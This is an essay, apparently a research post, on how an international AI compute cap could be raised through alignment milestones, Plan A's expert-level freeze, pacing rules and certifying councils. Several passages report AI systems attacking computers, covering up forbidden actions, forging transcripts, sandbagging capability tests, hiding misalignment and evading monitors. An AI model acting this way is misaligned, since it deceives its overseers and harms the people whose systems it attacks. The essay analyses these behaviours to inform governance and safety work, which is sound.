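Problems in alignment are much harder to state precisely than problems in mathematics. The Clay Institute's problems are precise, and mathematicians mostly agree about what would settle them. The question "Can people control an AI more capable than themselves?" isn't precise until someone defines control and capability, and researchers could then solve that narrow version without making anyone safer. They might also solve every problem on the list and still be in danger from one that nobody had thought to include.

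The list would also need to specify which answers raise the cap. The Millennium Prize for the P versus NP problem goes to whoever settles it, whichever way the answer goes. In alignment, a proof that no method can reliably detect a concealed goal would be a major discovery and a complete answer to the question. It would also be a strong reason to leave the cap where it is, but a treaty that only required researchers to "resolve" the problem would raise the cap anyway.

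Governments would also have to decide how many problems researchers must solve before the cap rises. If each solution raised the cap a little, researchers would do the easy problems first, and the cap might rise several times before anyone worked on the most important one. If the cap rose only after researchers had solved every problem, one badly worded problem could block any increase for decades. A sensible rule would allow no increase until researchers had solved the most important problems, provided that experts could agree on which ones those were.

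### The absence of AI incidents

A much simpler condition for raising the cap would be a period without serious harm from AI. Governments can already gather some of the evidence, and Finke notes that existing liability systems could measure the damage. Such a period would also test whether controls on misuse work in practice. But it would be only weak evidence about models that nobody has trained yet, because people would mostly use models at about today's level while the cap holds, and those might cause little harm even if their successors would be dangerous.

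An incident count would also be easy to manipulate. Finke worries that someone who wanted to keep the cap might cause incidents on purpose, and a company that wanted a higher cap would have reason not to report its own incidents. The AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The count could fall because models were better aligned, but also because fewer people misused them or fewer incidents were reported.

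Finke rates this condition highly for being easy to verify, which seems too generous. After the Hugging Face breach, neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the main model involved to find out why it acted as it did. People may agree that something bad happened and still disagree about whether it was an alignment failure, a security lapse or a user's fault.

Incidents are more useful as a reason to wait. Lindsey mentions several incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If well-studied models still do such things, governments have good reason to delay an increase in training compute, even if researchers have just reached a milestone in the laboratory.

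### Progress in the science or in one product

Unless the drafters are careful, most of these candidates measure a particular model. A field-wide milestone has to show that other people can use a discovery on models the discoverers have never seen.

| Candidate | What one success is evidence about | What would make it a measure of the science |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | The system that the proof covers | A method that other developers can apply to a whole class of useful systems |
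| Full account of features | The model that researchers explained | Independent teams producing equally complete accounts of new models |
| Resistance to attack | One model and its filters, against one group of testers | A published defence that still holds when other companies rebuild it, though this would mainly measure progress against misuse |
| Finding planted goals | A detection method, for the kinds of goal planted | Success on many companies' models, with goals that rivals planted |
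| Trustworthy written reasoning | One model, as its developer has trained it so far | A training method that keeps reasoning honest in successive models |
| List of open problems | The science, if the problems are well chosen | Solutions that make correct predictions about new models |
| Absence of incidents | Models already in use, and the people using them | Nothing: it can only support other evidence |

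Finding planted goals and solving a list of open problems come closest to measuring progress in alignment science, because both can test a general method or theory. Finding planted goals is the better first milestone because researchers can already run the experiments, and the results show how often a method misses a planted goal. A regulator needs to know that rate before relying on the method to approve individual models. Proofs and complete accounts of a model's features would be stronger evidence if researchers ever achieved them, but a compute cap that depended on either might never rise.

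Attack resistance and trustworthy reasoning are mainly properties of one developer's model, so they fit better in individual approval, the second step of the two-step design. There, a regulator can reasonably ask whether a company's filters work and whether its model's reasoning is still readable.

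## Whether to hold the cap at today's models or at more capable ones

Researchers would have to reach any of these milestones by studying models the cap allows. A low cap keeps those models relatively safe, but they may lack the faults that matter most. With a higher cap, researchers could observe more of those faults and get more help from AI, though everyone would face more danger while they worked. MIRI would stop at today's models. The AI Futures Project would let AI reach the level of the best human experts, then stop. Others, now including the head of Anthropic, want slower growth but have not chosen a stopping point.

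### Stopping now

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP applies only to new training, so alignment researchers would keep studying roughly today's models, for decades if necessary, without seeing how stronger ones behave.

Some supporters of a long halt hope that people will become more intelligent in the meantime. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan says that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky considers enhancing adult intelligence the top priority after a pause. Another participant thinks humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and would leave most decisions about superintelligence to smarter and wiser people in the future.

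Those people could be decades away. A researcher who had once proposed editing adults' genes wrote in the same discussion that this was far too optimistic, but that editing embryos would quite likely work within a couple of decades. Children born then would need another 20 years or more to grow up and learn the field, so the halt might have to last 40 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also doubts that smarter people would be more careful, since many of those now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. The other side replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced.

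Kokotajlo's main objection to a complete halt, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is that it would eventually break down and the race would resume at full speed. The project expects that even a well-run halt might collapse within a decade or so. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimated about a 50% chance that the agreement in the project's own plan would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. If governments made the agreement in 2029, that is a risk of about 6% a year. A halt with the same annual risk would have about an 8% chance of lasting 40 years.

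Governments could make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous by dismantling the chip industry. One critic of Plan A proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. The critic estimates that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give them time to repair the agreement.

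Kokotajlo thinks dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A, but he worries about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage if everyone else had advanced AI, but perhaps a large one if nobody did. The critic answers that most chips wear out after about five years and that foreign spies would probably notice such a project. Dismantling the industry seems the best safeguard against a sudden race, because factories are much easier to find and destroy than ideas. But governments would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world before they knew whether they would need it again.

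### Stopping at the level of the best experts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story. In the story, AI becomes the main issue in the American election of 2028, and the next president makes a deal with China. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the whole world then stops training new models for a time, while governments declare their chips and negotiate. Training resumes in the early 2030s under the shared capability ceiling described earlier. Governments freeze that ceiling in about 2035, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Companies build superintelligence in 2040, rather than in 2030 as they would have without government action.

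Kokotajlo describes the level of the freeze as a sweet spot, where AI is strong enough to transform the economy but weak enough for people to control with security measures that should work even if it has bad goals. Several AIs from different companies would watch everything each AI did. Specialists would train other AIs to get past the monitoring, and engineers would fix the weaknesses this exposed. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible for human-level work, because a human expert can still say what the AI should have done.

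The AIs would then help with alignment research, even though engineers would probably find them somewhat misaligned. Engineers would first have to make them honest enough to do the research properly. Kokotajlo suspects that a decade would be too short for human researchers alone, but that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might finish in a few years. They would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of human research every year. People could read only a tiny fraction of it, so they would have to rely on AIs to check the rest.

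During the freeze, companies could still build more chips and run more copies of the permitted models. In the story, the economy grows so fast that governments limit growth in chip and robot production to fourfold a year and let companies trade permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, quotes an American limit for 2032 of 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier for small clusters, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's entire cap, in about a fifth of a second.

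The permits are meant to keep growth from destabilising society, and Kokotajlo does not count them among the plan's core principles. They don't stop a company from using its chips for one enormous training run, which the capability ceiling is meant to prevent. They may even make restraint harder, because permit sales help pay for a dividend to every citizen that rises with the production of compute. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Voters would have a strong personal reason to want more chips, even if their government had good reason to build fewer.

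#### What would end the freeze

Plan A sets two conditions for the period after the freeze. People must be very certain that AI is fully aligned before governments give it final authority over anything like nuclear weapons. They must also have an alignment method that would provably work on superintelligence before anyone builds it. Astral Codex Ten calls this second condition a higher bar. In the story, researchers meet both conditions in about 2040, but Astral Codex Ten supports waiting until 2100 if the aligned AIs said they needed that long. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) add that the freeze could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

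This brings Plan A closer to a milestone rule than its dates suggest, but the plan has no agreed test for either condition. The closest it comes is the story's account of 2037 and 2038, when AI lie detectors become reliable and engineers learn to write an AI's goals directly into its weights. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the chance that lie detection will work in time at about 70%. It also points out that an AI might sincerely but wrongly believe it was aligned, and would then pass a lie detector. Governments would already have handed some authority to AI by the time anyone had to judge the second condition, so they would rely heavily on AIs to tell them whether it was safe to build something smarter.

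#### Objections to Plan A

The freeze would come very close to the danger it is meant to prevent. On the project's default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. If a country secretly broke the ceiling or a developer misjudged it, the others would have little time to react. The project's team puts the chance of a secret project reaching the expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%. The estimate is this low partly because such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal.

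Governments would also need to measure capability accurately, and a company near the ceiling would benefit from making its model look weaker than it was. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably expose this by training the model on the tasks it seemed to fail, while AI auditors checked whether the company had taught it to underperform. This approach is reasonable, but it would have to work for every leading model.

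*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements about what to allow. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress towards models that learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators don't, so the two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. A member of the project replied that this would still be better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. But a government that accepted the freeze could not know in advance what evidence would persuade the others to end it.

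The plan relies on mutual threats to protect the world if the deal fails. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could quickly destroy the other's new chips. Forethought doubts that either would carry out the threat. If China caught America cheating, it could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. The fear of retaliation that discourages an attack in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the punishment that the deal depends on.

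Kokotajlo accepts that concerns about this part of the plan are reasonable, and would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. But Kokotajlo thinks extra chips could be put to good use, because the safest way to build an AI may also be the least efficient. Current models reason largely in written words, which people can read. Future models might instead pass their internal numbers directly from one step to the next, which researchers call neuralese. This might be several times as efficient, but it would make a model's plans much harder to detect.

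A compute cap could push developers towards more dangerous designs. Suppose a model with readable reasoning takes ten times as much training compute as an equally capable one that reasons in neuralese, which people can't read. Under a capability ceiling, a company could choose the readable design and still reach the ceiling, if it could afford the chips. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the readable model would be only as capable as a neuralese model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The parties could reduce this problem by allowing more compute for designs that are easier to monitor, but they would need to agree on which designs qualified.

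The AI Futures Project puts the probability that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. In roughly ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, the results were much better on average than in exercises without one, though a few still ended very badly. This is weak evidence because the exercises assumed the political agreement that many critics doubt. Mowshowitz says Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require it but easy enough to solve before the agreement collapses.

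### Slowing down without a milestone

In their July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They were asking for the means to slow down, which governments would need under almost any of these plans.

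Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the breach at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

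Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

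*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large. It proposes legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company would be judging evidence that could hurt its own business.

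Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Under a milestone rule, the cap would stay until researchers got the result, however long that took. Kokotajlo thinks even a year is probably too short. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Pacing doesn't require anyone to define success in advance, but it leaves governments without a clear reason to keep waiting once the extra time is over.

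#### Proposals for American rules

The AI Futures Project has tentatively suggested four ways to begin pacing in the United States before an international agreement.

| Option | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for when the pause ends |
| Fixed shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress most while AI is still relatively weak |
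| Older models only | Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide which work counts as AI research |
| Maximum level of risk | Outside assessors must estimate a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at less than, for example, 1% a month | Companies and governments can put pressure on the assessors |

The fixed shares would leave 5% of a company's compute for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would find it very hard to tell safety work from other AI research. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and then have to give the results to its rivals. These requirements would also partly solve the free-rider problem described earlier, since every large company would have to pay for research that all could use.

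The group would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it only if the research proved useful without advancing capabilities too much. It would also allow some secrecy, because researchers might otherwise avoid testing their methods on a company's real models for fear of revealing how those models work.

A fixed share would not hold capability at any particular level. Global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI figures cited by 80,000 Hours. If a company's compute grew at that rate, 5% of it would equal the company's entire present supply after about two and a half years. A compute cap would still limit the largest training runs no matter how many chips the company bought. Regulators could raise the required shares as AI became more capable, but they would then need another basis for deciding how fast AI should improve.

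Making companies wait nine months before using a new model for research would work better against a sudden acceleration, because the models doing the research would then be far behind the newest ones. If AI improved slowly, the delay would make little difference. The delay would also give people more time to find out whether a new model was likely to sabotage research or try to pass its own goals on to its successor.

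The project regards a maximum level of risk as the best option if regulators could apply it well. Its example uses the same figures as Gan's main scenario, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The project supposes that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could then run a risk of roughly 1% a month. Over 18 months, this adds up to

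1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

The group calls this threshold enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group considers 1% a month only because it assumes other countries might keep racing, and it would adjust the limit if China adopted similar rules. Better alignment research would let companies move faster under this option, because assessors would lower their risk estimates. A company with an unusually safe model could go ahead before the rest of the field, as it could under case-by-case licensing.

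### What researchers can learn from weaker models

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Much of the evidence on alignment since then supports this. Researchers have learned a lot from models that recognise when they are being tested, agents that forge their own transcripts and reasoning models that leave out the real causes of their behaviour. They could not have observed most of this if training had stopped at the level of GPT-4. A cap at that level would also have left them with much weaker AI to help with their research.

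But Amodei had an obvious commercial interest in avoiding a pause in 2023, and a pause then could still have been useful. Governments could have started registering chips and training inspectors, which will take years whenever they begin. Researchers can also learn something new from old models, as Cammarata's recent work on an early image model shows. A supporter of a much stricter halt argues that large amounts of compute are basically useless for the kind of alignment research done at MIRI and by a few independent researchers. If so, a low cap would hardly slow that work.

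Even if Amodei is right about 2023, his argument does not show that governments should let capability grow now. It is a reason to wait until models show interesting faults, and many of today's models already do. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and people could keep studying them under MIRI's cap. In 2030, somebody could make the same complaint about the models of 2026.

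The greater difficulty with stopping now is that methods developed on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Kokotajlo mainly worries that a very capable AI could understand that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Researchers might get excellent results on models that were bad at hiding their goals, but the same tests might miss the first model that was good at it. Astral Codex Ten points out that stronger AIs would also have options that never came up in their training, so their good behaviour in familiar situations might not be much help in predicting what they would do.

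A new design could cause the same problem without any deception. If models reasoned in neuralese, meaning internal vectors instead of text, monitoring their written reasoning would become useless, even if researchers had shown that the reasoning was honest. In an early, milder sign of this, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's, which shows that at least one safety method can get worse as models improve.

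Plan A would narrow the gap, because researchers would develop their methods on AI much closer to superintelligence. Some gap would remain, and the last step could be the hardest. Astral Codex Ten says that the control measures for expert-level AI would not work on a true superintelligence. At that point, people could no longer rely on guarded data centres and monitoring to catch an alignment method's mistakes.

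There is still a good reason to delay the longest pause until AI is fairly capable. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that stronger AI can do more useful safety research and gives researchers better models to study. But the roadmap, a self-described very rough draft, is meant for a single company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, which may have time for only one short pause. According to the roadmap, a developer with a large lead could pause earlier and still have time to pause again later. An enforceable agreement would give everyone that time, so it could include several pauses at increasing levels of capability.

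Several pauses would also let researchers measure how well their methods carry over to more capable models. They could develop a method during one pause, then apply it unchanged to the models available at the next. Even under MIRI's cap, they could start by developing a method on models from 2024 and testing it on models from 2026. If it failed, governments would have strong evidence against raising the cap. If it succeeded, they would have some reason to allow a small increase but would still know little about a model with a completely different design.

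### Letting AI do the research

AI is already useful for some alignment research. In August 2026, AI agents succeeded in reducing ten measurable failures in small models.

This weakens the argument that governments need to raise the cap before AI can help with alignment. The agents that did this work already exist, and people could keep using them during a halt. Researchers could run many more copies, give them better tools and find out how much progress the agents can make without becoming more capable.

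The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that AI researchers could align systems smarter than themselves, as Plan A would eventually require. The agents were improving small models, and they could tell when a method had worked because the failures were measurable. Nobody has a similar score for a goal that a model is successfully hiding.

It would be sensible for governments to see how far today's agents can get before allowing stronger ones. If the agents kept making progress on the problem of hidden goals and on methods that carry over between models, governments would have less reason to accept the risk of new training. If progress stopped because the agents weren't capable enough, there would be a case for training a better research model.

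In that case, governments would be raising the cap because alignment science was stuck, whereas the milestone rule raises it when the science has advanced. An agreement could avoid this by allowing a supervised project to train one model above the cap for alignment research, while the cap stayed where it was for everyone else. Otherwise, companies could cite any lack of progress to argue for a higher cap.

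## Who sets the milestone, who certifies it and what happens by default

Someone has to decide whether alignment science has advanced, and nearly everyone qualified to decide has a stake in the answer. The decision involves three jobs: writing the milestone, judging whether researchers have reached it, and raising the compute cap.

There are good reasons to have different people set the milestone, certify it and control the cap. A group that both writes and judges a milestone can reinterpret its own wording when a result falls slightly short. Scientists who judge the milestone and also control the cap may vote based on whether they want larger models, not on the evidence. A government that judges the milestone itself can present a political choice as a scientific one. If a government wants to keep the cap after researchers have reached the milestone, it should have to say so openly.

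Splitting up the jobs also makes the verdict easier to ignore. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at today's AI companies, where outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A certifying body would be just as weak if governments could shelve its findings. An agreement could prevent this by raising the cap automatically, say six months after certification, unless governments voted to stop the increase. The certifying body would then have power, so its independence would matter much more.

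### Who could do each job

The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have the best access to evidence. It could examine the code and data for every training run above 10^22 FLOP and ask for copies of the model. It would be less independent, since the United States and China would fund it and appoint its director for a four-year term, renewable once. Neither country could dismiss the director alone, because the Executive Council acts only by consensus. But either could refuse a second term, so a director who wanted one would have to avoid offending either country.

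Finke considers a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly and must approve any relaxation. One option is to ask the council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The agreement should presumably end once the two estimates are close, although Finke's wording reverses this test.

Governments might accept the council's estimates and still disagree about what to do. If ending the cap would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, one government might find that intolerable while another accepted it for economic growth. They might also disagree about how to weigh mass unemployment against the danger of AI that nobody controls. Finke expects governments to be less willing to sign if the council settles such questions for them, because they would see that as a limit on their sovereignty. Giving the council a list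 of open problems, as described earlier, is more realistic.

Expert consensus could also mean agreement across the whole profession, as the Statement on Superintelligence seems to intend. A whole profession would be harder to pack than a small council, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert. A poll of 900 machine learning researchers and 100 alignment specialists that requires 80% approval could pass a method that most of the specialists reject. If 85% of the researchers and 40% of the specialists think the method works, total approval is 80.5%. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising ways to address them, and expects the answers to conflict at present, with no clear majority, but to converge as the risks become more apparent.

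National institutes already have some of the necessary skills. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute published, describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But such an institute answers to its own government, so a rival government has little reason to trust its verdict. An agreement could address this by requiring American and Chinese institutes to reproduce a result separately. In a test that involves finding planted goals, each could use its own staff and models, so neither would have to take the other's word. Either institute could still block the milestone by reporting a failure, so both should have to publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

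The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement, which is close to what a consensus condition needs. Its 40 members come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, and serve until February 2029. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), which created the panel, asks it to analyse existing research and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus briefs on particular issues. Under that mandate, the panel could probably report that researchers had reached a milestone but could not recommend a higher cap, which fits the separation of jobs well. The UN also confines the panel to non-military AI, which is a more serious limitation because the panel could say little about the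 projects that rival governments worry about most.

The panel can at least work quickly. On 21 September 2026, it published a brief on an incident about two months earlier, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling". The panel separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do, and did not predict a severe loss of control. A certifying body would need to be similarly careful.

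Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of alignment. They also question why it chose this incident first, and criticise its "structural opacity". The first complaint is a little unfair, since the panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But a certifying body would face the same objections with much more at stake, so it should publish its reasons for choosing each piece of evidence.

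Governments have the strongest claim to the last job because they can accept a risk on behalf of their citizens and be held accountable for it, but they are poorly suited to judging the science.

| Candidate | Writing the milestone | Judging whether researchers have reached it | Raising the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty's technical body | Possible, if it hires alignment researchers | Good access to models, but dependent on the governments that fund it | Only small technical changes |
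| Expert council | Well suited | Well suited, if members have no stake in the result | No mandate to accept risk for the public |
| National institutes | Can design the tests | Well suited to reproducing results, but only if rivals do so separately | No |
| UN scientific panel | Can report where scientists agree | Can review published evidence, but not military projects | Its mandate rules this out |
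| Governments by vote | Should approve the final wording | Poorly suited | Well suited |

The table omits companies because they would profit from a higher cap. They could still help write a milestone. Finke encourages them to develop their existing conditions for releasing models into sufficient conditions for relaxing an international agreement. An expert council could use their drafts, as long as the companies did not judge the results.

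### Finke's recommendation

Finke proposes that governments impose the cap before anyone has written the milestone. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

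The plan borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research because they were not yet certain enough to accept specific limits. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast to wait for research before setting limits, so the plan would set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. The delay would also let the organisation see how the cap affected safety research before it wrote the conditions.

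Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because some will be more worried about AI than others, and an organisation that decided alone might be too lax or too strict. The same organisation would both write the conditions and judge whether researchers had met them. Approval by the parties partly makes up for this, since the organisation could not change the agreed wording by itself. Once the parties had approved the conditions, the cap would rise when researchers met them. Governments would therefore make their main decision early, before they knew which country's companies would gain most from a higher cap.

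Finke doesn't explain the choice of five years or two. Both are short compared with the START nuclear treaty of 1991, which had a 15-year term and could be extended by five years. Five years is a reasonable time for writing the conditions, especially as researchers wouldn't have to meet them by then. But if the parties failed to agree on conditions in that time, the pause would last only five years. Scher and colleagues think a pause that short might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

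The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started could be free to train larger models by the time its rival was ready. Finke assumes that the members could neither predict nor prevent the rival's project. The four-month figure is uncertain, because the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. It is also fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

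Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal to protect the countries that stay. In Finke's scenario, that notice period could leave the departing country eight months behind its rival. Finke wants to protect the departing country, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. If most chips everywhere were under inspection, the longer period would be better, because a surprise like the one Finke describes would be much less likely.

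A more serious weakness is the number of parties that have to agree. Finke assumes that China and all the members of NATO sign, 33 countries in all. If each had an independent 98% chance of approving the conditions, the chance that all 33 approved would be 0.98^33, or about 51%. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen subset could be enough. The subset would have to include the United States and China, but leaving out most of the others would greatly reduce the risk of deadlock.

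### How often a council would be wrong

A council can also make the wrong decision without any deadlock. Take 15 experts who vote on whether researchers have reached a milestone, and suppose that each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. If researchers have not reached it, a simple majority certifies it anyway when at least eight members make a mistake. The chance of that is

Σ (from k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(15 − k) ≈ 5%,

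where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 15. The council as a whole is much more reliable than any one member, because the mistakes usually cancel out. Requiring more votes makes false certification rarer, but true milestones then fail more often.

| Votes needed | Chance of certifying a false milestone | Chance of rejecting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.4% | 28% |
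| 12 of 15 | 0.01% | 70% |

The number of votes required for certification should depend on how much worse it is to raise the cap wrongly than to keep it wrongly. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, requiring ten votes instead of eight is worthwhile when wrongly raising the cap is at least five times as bad as wrongly keeping it. Requiring twelve instead of ten is worthwhile only if wrongly raising the cap is about 120 times as bad. Someone who believes human extinction is at stake might accept that ratio. For most people, ten votes would be a sensible compromise, particularly as researchers could come back with better evidence after a rejection.

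False claims may also be much more common than true ones, because companies have a lot to gain from a higher cap. If only one claim in ten is true, nearly a third of the claims that a simple majority certifies will be false. Requiring ten votes reduces that to about 4%.

#### Shared mistakes

All these figures assume that members make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they would see the same evidence. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could fool all 15.

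Suppose that, when a milestone is false, there is a 10% chance that the evidence misleads every member. In the remaining cases, members err independently about 22% of the time, so each is still wrong 30% of the time overall. A simple majority now certifies a false milestone in about 11% of cases. Requiring 12 votes reduces this only to 10%, compared with about one in 11,000 when all mistakes were independent.

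If every council member makes the same mistake, no voting rule can correct it, but a second kind of evidence with different weaknesses might. If two tests each had a 10% chance of misleading the whole council, and their failures were independent, both would mislead it only 1% of the time. An agreement should therefore require separate teams and different methods before it requires a very large majority.

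#### Conflicts of interest

Some members may also vote the way their appointers want. If five of the 15 always voted for a higher cap, a false milestone would pass by simple majority whenever at least three of the other ten members were mistaken, which would happen about 62% of the time. With a 12-vote rule, it would pass about 1% of the time. A high threshold therefore protects much better against biased members than against shared mistakes.

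The same threshold makes it easier to block certification of a milestone that has been met. Four members who always voted against could keep the cap in place forever, because only 11 votes would remain. They might do so for reasons other than caution. A government might want to hold back a rival's companies, or a company might want to protect its lead over smaller competitors.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define independent checkers as people who take no pay from the organisation they check and do not answer to it, even if they work inside its building. They also propose that a decision-maker record the evidence, any challenges and the names of those responsible before acting. The challengers' names would stay confidential, so that junior staff could object without damaging their careers. They wrote these rules for companies, but the rules would also suit a certifying body well, where a council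 member who ignored a serious objection would at least have to explain why.

### How well experts and AI models judge safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether a 30% error rate is high for experts. The study tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

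Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with people who had not joined the same discussion, so two researchers could not raise the figure just by persuading each other.

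They then selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Even on these clearer cases, they estimated that another expert would agree 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gave 83%, but covered only 50 of the pairs.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, though the two are related. If each comparison has a right answer and two people each find it 70% of the time, independently, they agree in

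0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of cases. That lies between the researchers' agreement at first sight and their agreement when confident. By the same reasoning, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, and 77% a rate of about 13%. An assumed error rate of 30% is therefore plausible for difficult judgments, but probably too pessimistic for clear ones.

A certifying council would have some advantages over these researchers. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, whereas a council could spend months. It would also judge finished research, and counting how many planted goals a method found is much easier than predicting whether an idea will work. But the council would still have to decide whether the planted goals resembled real ones. More time would fix the disagreements in the study that came from careless reading, but probably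 not those about how well particular techniques would work.

The results suggest a council should let members abstain when unsure and count abstentions separately. It could also split into two groups that vote before they speak to each other, because discussion may correct mistakes but can also spread them.

AI models are not ready to replace the experts. The best one, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Letting council members consult AI is also risky because, if all 15 relied on the same model, they would share its mistakes.

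### What happens if nobody decides

Even a good council needs governments to act on its verdict. Suppose two governments must both approve a higher cap, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing regardless of the evidence. At least one would refuse 36% of the time, and the outcome would then depend entirely on the default.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the cap stays in place by default. The Executive Council must hold a review conference every three years and invite all the parties, but the conference has no power to raise the cap. A government that likes the cap can therefore keep it by doing nothing. This guards against a hasty increase, but a government that sees no prospect of change may start preparing to cheat or leave.

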